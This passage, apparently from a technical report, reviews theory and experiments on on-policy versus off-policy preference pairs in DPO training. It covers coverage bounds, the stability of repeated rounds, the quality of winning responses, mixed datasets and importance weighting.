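For responses that do appear in the data, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives the size of the update. With learning rate $\eta$, and again ignoring the effect of one response on another, the implicit reward changes in one step by approximately

$$2\eta\; p(x,y)\,\big[w(x,y) - \hat w(x,y)\big]\left(\frac{\partial \hat r(x,y)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{2}.$$

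Here $p(x,y)$ is how often the prompt and response appear together, $w$ is the response's true average win rate against its opponents in the dataset, and $\hat w$ is the win rate the current policy predicts. The update is large when the predicted win rate is far from the true one and the response appears often in the dataset.

With on-policy pairs, $p(x,y)$ is proportional to the model's probability of the response, so training quickly corrects mistakes about responses that the model gives often. If the other factors are equal, a good response that the model gives once in 1,000 samples gets a hundredth of the update of one that it gives once in 10. But as the rare response becomes more likely, the next batch contains more examples of it and the next update is larger, which doesn't happen with a fixed dataset.

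### Coverage that improves during training

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this feedback can help. In each round of its procedure, the current model produces a batch of pairs, annotators label them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch alone. The reference policy stays the same throughout.

One analysis assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry and that the log of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a weighted sum of known features, up to a constant for each prompt. It also assumes that some set of weights gives the optimal policy exactly. Coverage then depends on features instead of individual responses. A pair's label gives information about a feature's weight only if the two responses differ in that feature, so coverage is poor if a feature varies much less among the sampled responses than among the optimal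 policy's responses.

Let $r_k$ be the distance between the weights after round $k$ and the optimal weights, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the optimum. With $n$ pairs per round, the error bound has the form

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{c}{n}\,C(r_k),$$

where $c$ collects everything else, including the number of features. If $n$ is large enough for the first round to bring the policy closer to the optimum, coverage is better in the second round, the same number of labels gives a smaller error, and so on. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

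For illustration, take their crudest bound on coverage, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, and treat the error bound as exact. Start at a distance of 3 and let $n/c = 200$:

| Batches labelled | Distance, new pairs each round | Distance, all pairs from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Sampling from the starting model would take about 330 batches to match the fourth round of new pairs. But if each batch were a tenth of the size, the bound after one round would be 4.5, which is worse than the starting distance, so the argument would fail at the first step.

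Suppose the initial weights are at most $R$ from the optimum. To get within $\epsilon$ of it, offline learning needs at least on the order of $C(R)/\epsilon^2$ labels in the worst case. The on-policy procedure needs about $R^2/\epsilon^2$ or $C(R)\ln(R/\epsilon)$, whichever is larger, ignoring further logarithmic factors. Poor initial coverage can increase both requirements through $C(R)$, but this factor is multiplied by $1/\epsilon^2$ in offline learning and only by $\ln(R/\epsilon)$ in the on-policy procedure. These rates assume that $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which keeps the true rewards bounded.

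In this theorem, a fixed dataset sampled from the starting model counts as offline, so the slow rate applies even to pairs that are on-policy when training begins. Kim and colleagues note that if the responses come from a different model, that model's coverage replaces the starting model's. A dataset from a stronger model could therefore do better than one from the model being trained. Under the theorem, responses are more useful when they are similar to those of the optimal policy, and repeated on-policy sampling is one way to get them.

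Their experiments agree with the theory but don't isolate the mechanism. On TL;DR, they trained a small Pythia model for five rounds, and in each round a larger reward model labelled two new responses per prompt. The model's win rate and reward rose well above those of a control trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs. The control levelled off early and then got worse. But the on-policy model was also trained on five times as many labelled pairs, so the extra data may explain some of its advantage. On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds, compared with 41.3% for three epochs of off-policy DPO.

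### When judging is easier than generating

Kim and colleagues assume new, accurate labels in every round. In practice, the labels often come from a reward model trained on the original human comparisons, so new responses add no information about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why on-policy training should help in this case. They prove that if reward models and policies can express exactly the same rewards, and optimization is perfect, then learning a reward model and optimizing against it leads to the same policy as DPO, whatever the coverage of the data. (Song and colleagues found a difference because they assumed a bound on the reward model that DPO's implicit reward doesn't have.)

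Their experiments nevertheless found a clear gap. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same human comparisons of TL;DR summaries, starting from the same supervised model. For online DPO, they sampled 25 new summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst with the same loss and settings. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o:

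| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% |
| The same, for two epochs | 52.2% |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3% |

Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward model is simpler to learn than a policy. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a reward model will learn more from the human comparisons than a policy trained on them directly. Online training then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model.

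Several results support this. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. The gap between online and offline DPO also largely disappeared on two tasks designed to make judging no easier than generating. On two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary that the model isn't given. Judging a summary would require the reference, and a model with the reference could copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352 on this task and offline DPO scored 0.354.

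The two-word result fits a coverage explanation just as well, because there are far fewer two-word summaries to cover. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that coverage plays a part. In that experiment, all the original pairs came from the supervised model and GPT-4o picked the winners. Online DPO from the supervised model then did only about as well as offline DPO, although online DPO from the DPO model still helped. Some of the gain in the main experiment may therefore have come from replacing other models' summaries with the model's own. Choosing the best and worst of 25 also gives a stronger contrast than the human comparisons had.

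If judging is easier than generating, the advantage should vanish with enough human comparisons, because the policy could then learn everything directly from them. But Swamy and colleagues found that the advantage stayed about the same at every dataset size they tried. They take this to mean that even the full dataset is far too small.

A fixed dataset can bring the same benefit if a reward model labels responses sampled from the model before training.

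### Responses the model never produces

A model can't learn from on-policy sampling about responses it doesn't give. Suppose a useful behaviour, such as checking a proof by a second method, appears in one response in 100,000. A developer who draws two responses for each of 60,000 prompts has about a 30% chance of never seeing it. Even if it appears once or twice, the model will learn very little about its value from DPO. A stronger model might show it in half of its responses.

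The coverage improvement principle doesn't remove this limit, because the first batch has to be large enough to make progress from the starting model. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any method that samples from the starting model, online or offline, needs roughly as many samples as that model's coverage constant to begin learning. When initial coverage is very poor, using responses from another source may be more efficient.

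### Repeated rounds

A developer who runs several rounds also has to choose a reference policy for each one. Many use the latest model, but this weakens the KL penalty. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry and each round solves its problem exactly, DPO multiplies the odds of one response over another by the same factor in every round. If annotators prefer the better response three to one and $\beta = 1$, its odds triple after one round and are 243 times as high after five. Kim and colleagues make the same point about REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward instead of labels. REBEL's win rate on general chat peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a version that subtracted the reward it had already learned reached 44.1% in the fifth.

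Chen and colleagues study the long-run behaviour of IPO when both the reference policy and the sampling distribution depend on the latest model. In round $t$, the reference policy is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 0$ keeps the original reference policy and $\alpha = 1$ uses the latest model. The responses come from the latest model with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise from a fixed source. Since IPO depends on average win rates against the sampled responses, each round changes the problem that the next round solves.

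**Oscillation.** If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, then a policy that favours A makes A a common opponent, which helps C, which in turn helps B. With a uniform reference policy and a uniform fixed source, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy keeps oscillating around equal probabilities whenever it starts close to them, but not exactly at them, and

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

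(This and the next two formulas use this report's $\beta$, which is the reciprocal of theirs.) With win rates of 75%, $\beta = 0.1$ and the original reference policy, the left-hand side is 2.1 if all responses are on-policy and 0.52 if half are. Replacing half of the on-policy responses therefore removes the instability. If the reference policy is always the latest model, any on-policy sampling causes oscillation.

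**Stability.** For any preferences, the policy converges to a single limit from any starting point if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\big\|_2 < 1,$$

where $P$ is the table of true win rates and the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix $P - \tfrac12$ can stretch a vector. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the cyclic example with $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, it requires $\beta$ to be above 0.22, although oscillation is certain only below 0.14. It also becomes much stricter with more responses. For 100 responses in which the higher-ranked one always wins, $\beta$ would have to be above 16, so the formula is more useful for the direction of its advice than for choosing actual settings. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\beta$, fewer on-policy responses and a reference policy closer to the original.

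**Collapse.** Without cycles, the risk is that the policy concentrates on one response. Chen and colleagues assume a strict form of strong transitivity. If the reference policy is always the latest model, the probability of the top-ranked response approaches 100%. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both below 1, its probability is eventually at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{\exp\!\big(\frac{\lambda\delta}{2\beta(1-\alpha)}\big) - 1},$$

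where $\delta$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest difference between neighbouring responses' average win rates against the fixed source. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a smallest difference of 10 percentage points, the bound is 91% for $\alpha = 0.95$. For $\alpha = 0$ it is negative and so gives no information.

Concentrating on the best response can be acceptable, but it removes the diversity that the KL penalty is partly meant to protect. It also leaves almost nothing to compare in later rounds.

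Chen and colleagues report similar behaviour for DPO. However, if Bradley-Terry holds exactly and the reference policy stays fixed, DPO has the same solution in every round, so neither problem arises. If the reference policy is partly updated instead, the rounds converge to the policy that a single round would give with $\beta(1-\alpha)$ in place of $\beta$. Setting $\alpha = 0.9$ therefore has the same long-run effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

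To check the IPO results, they ran the update formula for 3,000 rounds on the four-response preference tables they had built from HelpSteer. In the tables with cycles, oscillations grew on average as $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ increased, though their size varied widely between tables. In the strongly transitive tables, increasing either one drove the policy towards a single response. These simulations used known win rates and trained no language model, so they don't show how many rounds of training would cause either problem in a real model. In the chat experiment by Kim and colleagues, which kept the reference policy fixed, on-policy DPO was still improving in its third and final round.

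## Experiments comparing on-policy and off-policy pairs

A clean test of whether on-policy pairs are better would train the same model twice, with the same prompts and labeller, and change only which model wrote the responses. This is hard to arrange because another model's responses usually differ from the trained model's own in quality, length and variety, and the labeller may judge them less accurately. Most published comparisons change several of these things at once.

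The expectation that on-policy pairs work better comes largely from two 2024 studies, by Tajwar and co-authors and by Tang and co-authors, which both favoured training on the model's own responses. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, point out weaknesses in this early evidence. Tajwar and co-authors worked in a controlled setting that differs from ordinary language-model alignment, and the gap that Tang and co-authors found was smallest on their most general task, side-by-side comparisons of chatbot answers. Several other early studies compared DPO with reinforcement learning, which changed the algorithm along with the data, and their results conflicted. According to *Humanline* (2025), the view by then was that online training can reach better performance but needs more compute and time and is less stable.

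### Fresh and stale responses

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of letting a model's own responses go out of date during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses written by a copy of the model, and varied how often they updated the copy to the latest weights. In offline training they never updated it. Every run began with on-policy pairs, because the copy was identical to the model at the start.

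For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and each pair had a random correct solution and a random incorrect one. For chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. The results below are accuracies on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Copy refreshed | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
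|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online) | 58.7 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

Refreshing helped a lot, but the frequency hardly mattered. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after each one, and the differences among the refreshed runs are about the size of the standard errors. The low Arena-Hard score for refreshing every 10 updates disappears when an older GPT-4 is the judge. Online DPO also did about as well as GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method. GRPO scored 58.1 on Math500 and 59.1 on AlpacaEval.

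The design may exaggerate the gap on chat. Lanchantin and colleagues used only 1,000 chat prompts and trained for 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes through the prompts. They kept the best checkpoint from each run, so overtraining alone can't explain the offline result, but a larger fixed dataset might have narrowed the gap. In some runs they also updated the reference policy along with the copy, which loosens the KL penalty. A refreshed copy also writes better responses because the model has improved, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more recent responses from the effect of better ones.

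Some of the improvement was also specific to chat. The model trained online on chat fell from 47.4 to 35.0 on Math500, and its responses grew longer because the reward model gave long answers higher scores.

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found no benefit from online training in a small test on Danish. They trained EuroLLM-9B on its own responses and tested it on EuroEval, which covers reading comprehension, knowledge and similar skills. Offline DPO raised the score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO left it within 0.2 points of the starting model's. They suggest that online training lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used an outside reward model for chat, and their scores rose sharply. The choice of tests may explain the disagreement better, since a chat judge probably favors many of the same responses as a reward model,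 while reading comprehension is scored against correct answers.

### Responses from another model

A second group of experiments replaces the trained model's responses with those of a different model. Huang and Goyal made three versions of their best-and-worst-of-five dataset, changing only the model that wrote the responses. They trained two small Llama models on each version, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

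| Source of both responses | LLaMA-2-7B: AlpacaEval | LLaMA-2-7B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3.2-1B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3.2-1B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.6 | 8.9 | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| The trained model | 22.4 | 16.7 | 22.8 | 18.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.9 | 11.6 | 24.6 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 10.4 | 19.4 | 16.0 |

On-policy pairs were clearly best for LLaMA-2. For Llama-3.2, the two benchmarks disagree about whether the model's own responses or Gemma's were better.

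Although the pairs were built with the same procedure, the gap between the best and worst responses' ArmoRM scores was 2.5 times as large for Llama-3.2 as for Gemma, and 1.7 times as large for LLaMA-2. The on-policy datasets therefore had larger score gaps as well as a different source of responses.

Huang and Goyal think the source matters mainly because it introduces irrelevant differences between the responses, such as style. To score a pair, they rescale its reward margin with a logistic function and divide the result by the distance between the responses. The distance combines the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other with the gap between their log probabilities under the starting model. Across their datasets, the average ratio had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the margin alone.

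They also tested the idea without changing the source of the responses. For each prompt, they picked the existing pair with the highest ratio instead of the one with the widest margin. Llama-3.2 improved with each of the three sets of responses they tried, including Mistral's. Developers can therefore get some of the benefit of on-policy pairs by choosing more similar responses from another model.

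How pairs are labeled can matter more than which models wrote the responses. Llama-3.2 scored 20.0 on AlpacaEval after training on Huang and Goyal's Gemma-Mistral pairs with ArmoRM picking the winners. It scored 10.3, worse than before training, when the same responses were labeled so that Gemma's always won. For LLaMA-2 the scores were much closer, at 14.1 and 13.3. These two datasets aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because each pair has one response sampled from each model instead of the best and worst of five.

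Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a larger model and concluded that on-policy data is essential. They sampled 64 responses per prompt in seven languages and scored them with a reward model. The winner was the response with the highest score, and the loser was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean. They trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs of either its own responses or aya-3B's.

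Their numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. When EuroLLM-9B was trained on all seven languages together, its EuroEval score rose by an average of 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 points with aya-3B's. Danish improved more with aya-3B's. Aya-3B is also a third of the size of EuroLLM-9B, and Zhang and colleagues sampled from it at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B. At 0.1, most of the 64 responses will be very similar, which leaves little to choose between. The experiment therefore changed both the source and the quality of the data, though Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the source alone. They report no comparison with another model's responses on open-ended chat, where EuroLLM-9B improved more clearly.

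Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, varied the source of the winner and the loser separately, using problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. For on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight solutions from the model, with the reference solution to hand. The off-policy winners were the reference solutions themselves, and the off-policy losers came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model. This table gives the percentage of test solutions that received full marks from GPT-4:

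| Winner | Loser | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Reference solution | Model's own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Model's own | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Reference solution | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

For the 13B model, changing the loser did more harm than changing the winner. This fits Yan and colleagues' theory that DPO quickly lowers the probability of losers the model was already unlikely to produce, and shifts that probability to responses outside the dataset. The losers' probabilities also fell most slowly in the fully on-policy run. But the 33B model showed no such pattern, and fully off-policy pairs came within a point of on-policy ones.

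The labeling method also changed with the source of the solutions. GPT-4 compared the two solutions only in the fully on-policy pairs. In all other pairs, the source determined the winner, so the results in the last three rows may reflect what the model learned about each source's style as much as any effect of off-policy sampling.

### Starting models of different strength

Whether a model should learn from its own responses may depend on how good they are. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, gave several models two rounds of DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. In each round, the responses came either from UltraFeedback's own pool of models (off-policy) or from the model being trained (on-policy). PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

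| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 7.2 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 9.3 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 7.7 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.8 |

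In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from on-policy pairs as from off-policy pairs, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from off-policy pairs as from on-policy pairs. Zephyr did best by far when it trained first on other models' responses and then on its own. Phi-2 and Pythia-6.9B also did slightly better with off-policy pairs, but both always won less than 7% of their comparisons, and most of the differences were around a point or less. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error at a 5% win rate is about 0.8 points.

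Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and rarely produces responses that match them, so it learns most from varied responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already gives decent answers and learns more from high-quality responses. They describe the change between stages as gradual.

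A preference model, PairRM, compares a model's responses with those in the off-policy dataset to determine which stage the model is in. If the model's own responses win more than half of the comparisons, it is in the second stage and should train on them. Before training, Llama-3's responses won 62% of the time, Zephyr's 40%, Qwen's 35% and Phi-2's 23%. Zephyr's win rate rose to 66% after one off-policy round. The test correctly predicted the better source of pairs in almost every case. The clearest exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round, when its responses won 58% of comparisons but it still gained more from off-policy pairs. Its win rate was only 46% in a length-adjusted comparison, so PairRM may have been rewarding length.

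The test measures only which responses the labeller prefers. On its own, it supports a simpler rule with no stages, which is to train on whichever source has the better responses. The evidence that diversity matters comes from a further experiment on Zephyr. Sun and colleagues made a third dataset from Llama-3's responses to the same prompts, again labelled by PairRM. Llama-3's responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and they were off-policy for Zephyr. The gains in win rate were:

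| Source of the pairs | Gain in the first round | Gain in the second round, after an UltraFeedback round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's pool | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Zephyr's own responses were better than UltraFeedback's but more uniform, and training on them helped much less. Quality alone can't explain this result, but diversity and length are both possible reasons. Zephyr's answers were unusually short at first. Training on UltraFeedback's pairs more than doubled their average length, while training on Zephyr's own pairs increased it by about half. AlpacaEval's length adjustment may not remove the whole effect.

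The second round gives a rough estimate of the effect of the pairs' source. Zephyr's own pairs beat UltraFeedback's by 9.5 points, but Llama-3's pairs, which were also off-policy, beat UltraFeedback's by about 5.5. The remaining 4 points or so could be due to Zephyr having written the responses. Without the length adjustment, this difference disappears, with win rates of 36.9% for Zephyr's pairs and 37.0% for Llama-3's. This is only one model on one benchmark, but few other experiments allow such a calculation.

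The results were similar with SLiC-HF, a different preference loss, with one exception. Llama-3's win rate fell to 12.7%, about half its starting value, after training on off-policy pairs and then on-policy ones.

### The quality of the winning response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varies the quality of the responses more carefully. For each UltraFeedback prompt, a Skywork reward model ranked five responses as best, high, medium, low and worst. The paper then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations of these responses and averaged the results of three runs. Before this training, Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval.

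When the loser was always the worst response, improving the winner from low to best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the winner was always the best response, improving the loser from worst to high lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6. The winner's quality therefore seems to matter far more than the loser's.

Improving the winner also widens the gap between the two responses, so another experiment separated these effects. When both responses improved and the gap stayed nearly constant, the score rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the winners stayed the same and the gap widened because the losers were worse, the score rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

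This is good evidence that quality can produce differences as large as those other studies attribute to on-policy sampling. But it applies mostly to chat. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, improving the winner from low to best quality raised accuracy by only about a point. The reward model that ranked the responses may also share some of the AlpacaEval judge's preferences.

The paper also tested pairs in which the winner is a fixed, high-quality response and the loser comes from the current model. This turns out to be almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the winners. When $\beta$ is small, DPO gives every pair nearly equal weight, so the average update is roughly proportional to

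$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

If the losers are unselected samples from $\pi_\theta$, the second average is zero, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. This leaves the push towards the winners and a small term from the KL penalty. In the experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8, and the differences on most other tests were even smaller.

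The same reasoning may explain why Yan and colleagues gained so little from pairing reference solutions with the model's own. If DPO mostly teaches the model to imitate the winners, it can help only if the winners are good examples. A terse textbook solution may be correct but still a poor example for a model that needs to write out its reasoning. The argument doesn't fully apply to their experiment, though, because GPT-4 had selected the model's worst solutions as losers.

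### Different tasks and mixed datasets

Li and Khashabi tried to settle the disagreement by changing only the source of the data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B-SFT for one epoch on either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own, and used a Skywork reward model to label both. UltraFeedback supplied two responses per prompt. For the on-policy data, they sampled multiple responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst. If they sampled more than two, the on-policy pairs also had the advantage of being selected from a larger set.

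Li and Khashabi compared on-policy and off-policy pairs on four kinds of AlpacaEval prompt. With Llama-3.1, training on on-policy pairs scored 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. They conclude that on-policy pairs work better for tasks with a right answer and off-policy pairs for open-ended ones. The advantage in mathematics and coding didn't grow with response length, so longer answers probably don't explain it.

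The finding for open-ended tasks is less certain. A win rate of 30% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4.6 points, and each category contains only part of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so a deficit of about 3 points could easily be chance. Before running the experiment, Li and Khashabi predicted that the source would make little difference on open-ended tasks, and the results fit that prediction at least as well as their final conclusion. Lanchantin and colleagues also found large gains on chat with on-policy responses, which shows that these can work well for open-ended prompts, at least when developers keep refreshing them.

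Averaged over all prompts, the source made almost no difference, but mixing the two sources helped. Li and Khashabi's method, SimpleMix, draws responses from both sources with equal probability and keeps the total number of pairs the same. These are the AlpacaEval scores, including a repeat of the experiment on HelpSteer2:

| Model and prompts | No training | Off-policy | On-policy | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
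| Tülu-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Li and Khashabi report that mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs improved results by an average of 6.03 points over using a single source, but that figure matches only the Tülu results. For Llama-3.1, the average improvement was 3.0 points. In all four cases, mixing also scored 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than adding the on-policy KL penalty that Song and colleagues proposed. An equal split beat the other ratios tested.

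It isn't clear why mixing helps. One idea is that the other models' responses add diversity, so Li and Khashabi tried to get more diverse responses from Llama-3.1 itself, by asking for them in the prompt or by raising the sampling temperature. None of the resulting datasets did as well as the mixture. But their responses also had far lower average reward-model scores, between −9.4 and −10.8, compared with −3.4 for the mixture, so better responses may explain the mixture's advantage.

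Another test supports this explanation. Li and Khashabi trained on subsets of UltraFeedback, choosing pairs by total reward, by the size of the reward gap, by how dissimilar the responses were, or by how likely the starting model was to produce them. Choosing by total reward gave the best results except when they kept half the data. If the source of the responses mattered most, choosing the most likely ones should have done well. However, they measured likelihood by summing log probabilities, which favours short responses unless the sum is adjusted for length. Combining the best 40% of UltraFeedback with the same number of on-policy pairs improved on the ordinary mixture.

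*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives independent evidence that a small amount of on-policy data can be enough. It mixed losing responses from the model itself into an existing dataset. With high-quality winners, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, and a 20% share did no better. With low-quality winners, the score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. The average quality of the winners stayed the same, so better winners can't explain the improvement. The 4.9-point gain with high-quality winners was also larger than the 2.9 points gained by changing the loser from high to worst quality, which suggests that the source of a losing response matters beyond its reward score. However, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points when the winners were high-quality.

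### How much the source itself matters

The table below gives the difference between on-policy and off-policy training in each study, and what else changed. Positive numbers mean on-policy pairs did better. Lanchantin and colleagues compare fresh and stale responses from the same model.

| Study | Difference in points | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Math500: +5.0; AlpacaEval: +23.4 | Response quality; in some runs, the reference policy |
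| Huang and Goyal (Gemma as the other source) | AlpacaEval: LLaMA-2 +6.5, Llama-3.2 −1.8 | Reward margin, quality, style |
| Zhang and colleagues | EuroEval: +0.2 | Generator size, sampling temperature |
| Yan and colleagues | Full marks: 13B +10.3, 33B +0.8 | Who wrote the solutions and how the winner was chosen |
| Sun and colleagues (first round) | AlpacaEval: Llama-3 +6.3, Zephyr −7.1, Qwen −2.4 | Quality, diversity, length |
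| Li and Khashabi | AlpacaEval: −0.6 to +0.9 | Quality, diversity, possibly selection |

The studies disagree about whether on-policy or off-policy pairs work better, and none of the differences they report isolates the effect of the responses' source. Sun and colleagues came closest when they trained Zephyr on Llama-3's responses, as did *What Matters in Data for DPO?* when it added on-policy losing responses. These comparisons put the effect of the source at roughly 4 to 5 points on AlpacaEval. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, changing the quality of the winning responses made a difference of about 7 to 11 points, though this depends on how much better the winners were.

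A model that already writes good answers seems to gain from training on its own answers, especially if the developer occasionally samples new ones. A weak model may do better starting with responses from stronger models. Mixed datasets look like a sensible default when the developer doesn't know which case applies, although the evidence comes mainly from two 8-billion-parameter models.

An experiment that matched the sources on quality would be more informative than another comparison of unmatched datasets. A researcher could sample many responses from each source, score them, and keep pairs that match across sources in winner score, reward gap and length. The researcher would also need to check the labeller's accuracy on each source separately, because a reward model may be less reliable on one model's responses than on another's. Training settings also complicate the comparison, because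 a learning rate or $\beta$ that suits one source may work less well for the other. Li and Khashabi acknowledge that they may not have found the best settings for each kind of data.

All the labels in these experiments came from reward models, language-model judges or answer-checking programs, and most of the benchmarks used a language model as the judge. The results are therefore better evidence of how well DPO transfers an automated judge's preferences than of how well it learns people's. None of the studies compared the implicit rewards that models learned from different sources on a shared set of pairs. A higher benchmark score could therefore mean either that a model learned the same values more accurately or that it learned different ones.

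## Importance weighting of preference pairs

An importance weight multiplies one observation's contribution to the loss, so that a sample from one distribution can be used in place of a sample from another. Weighting appeals to developers because it needs no new responses or labels. But the right weight depends on what is wrong with the dataset, and some datasets are better used without weights.

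### What the weight should correct

Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, in *What Are We Weighting For?* (2015), advise economists to work out why they want weights before using them. In the World Bank's *Tools of the trade*, Jed Friedman summarizes the three reasons they consider: getting more precise estimates when some observations are noisier than others, correcting for endogenous sampling, and estimating the average of an effect that varies.

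The case for weights is clearest under endogenous sampling, which for preference pairs means that selection depends on the label. Each pair's weight is one divided by the probability of keeping it given which response won, which is Manski and Lerman's correction applied to labels. Often the builder doesn't know these probabilities. For the three-annotator unanimity filter with a 70% preference for A, the weights should be $1/0.49 \approx 2$ for A's wins and $1/0.09 \approx 11$ for B's. Calculating them requires the 70% figure, which the builder collected the labels to estimate. If the builder still has the discarded votes, restoring them is better than weighting.

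Weights can also help when the preference model is misspecified, because the fitted rewards then depend on how often the dataset compares each pair. Each pair's weight is its frequency in a target distribution divided by its frequency in the dataset. In the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, DPO favored the wrong response when comparisons of responses 1 and 3 were ten times as common as the others. Giving each of those comparisons a weight of 0.1 restores the solution DPO finds when all pairs are equally common, and raises the average true reward from 0.90 to 1.17. The developer has to choose the target distribution. A common choice is the distribution of the trained model's own responses, since users will see those.

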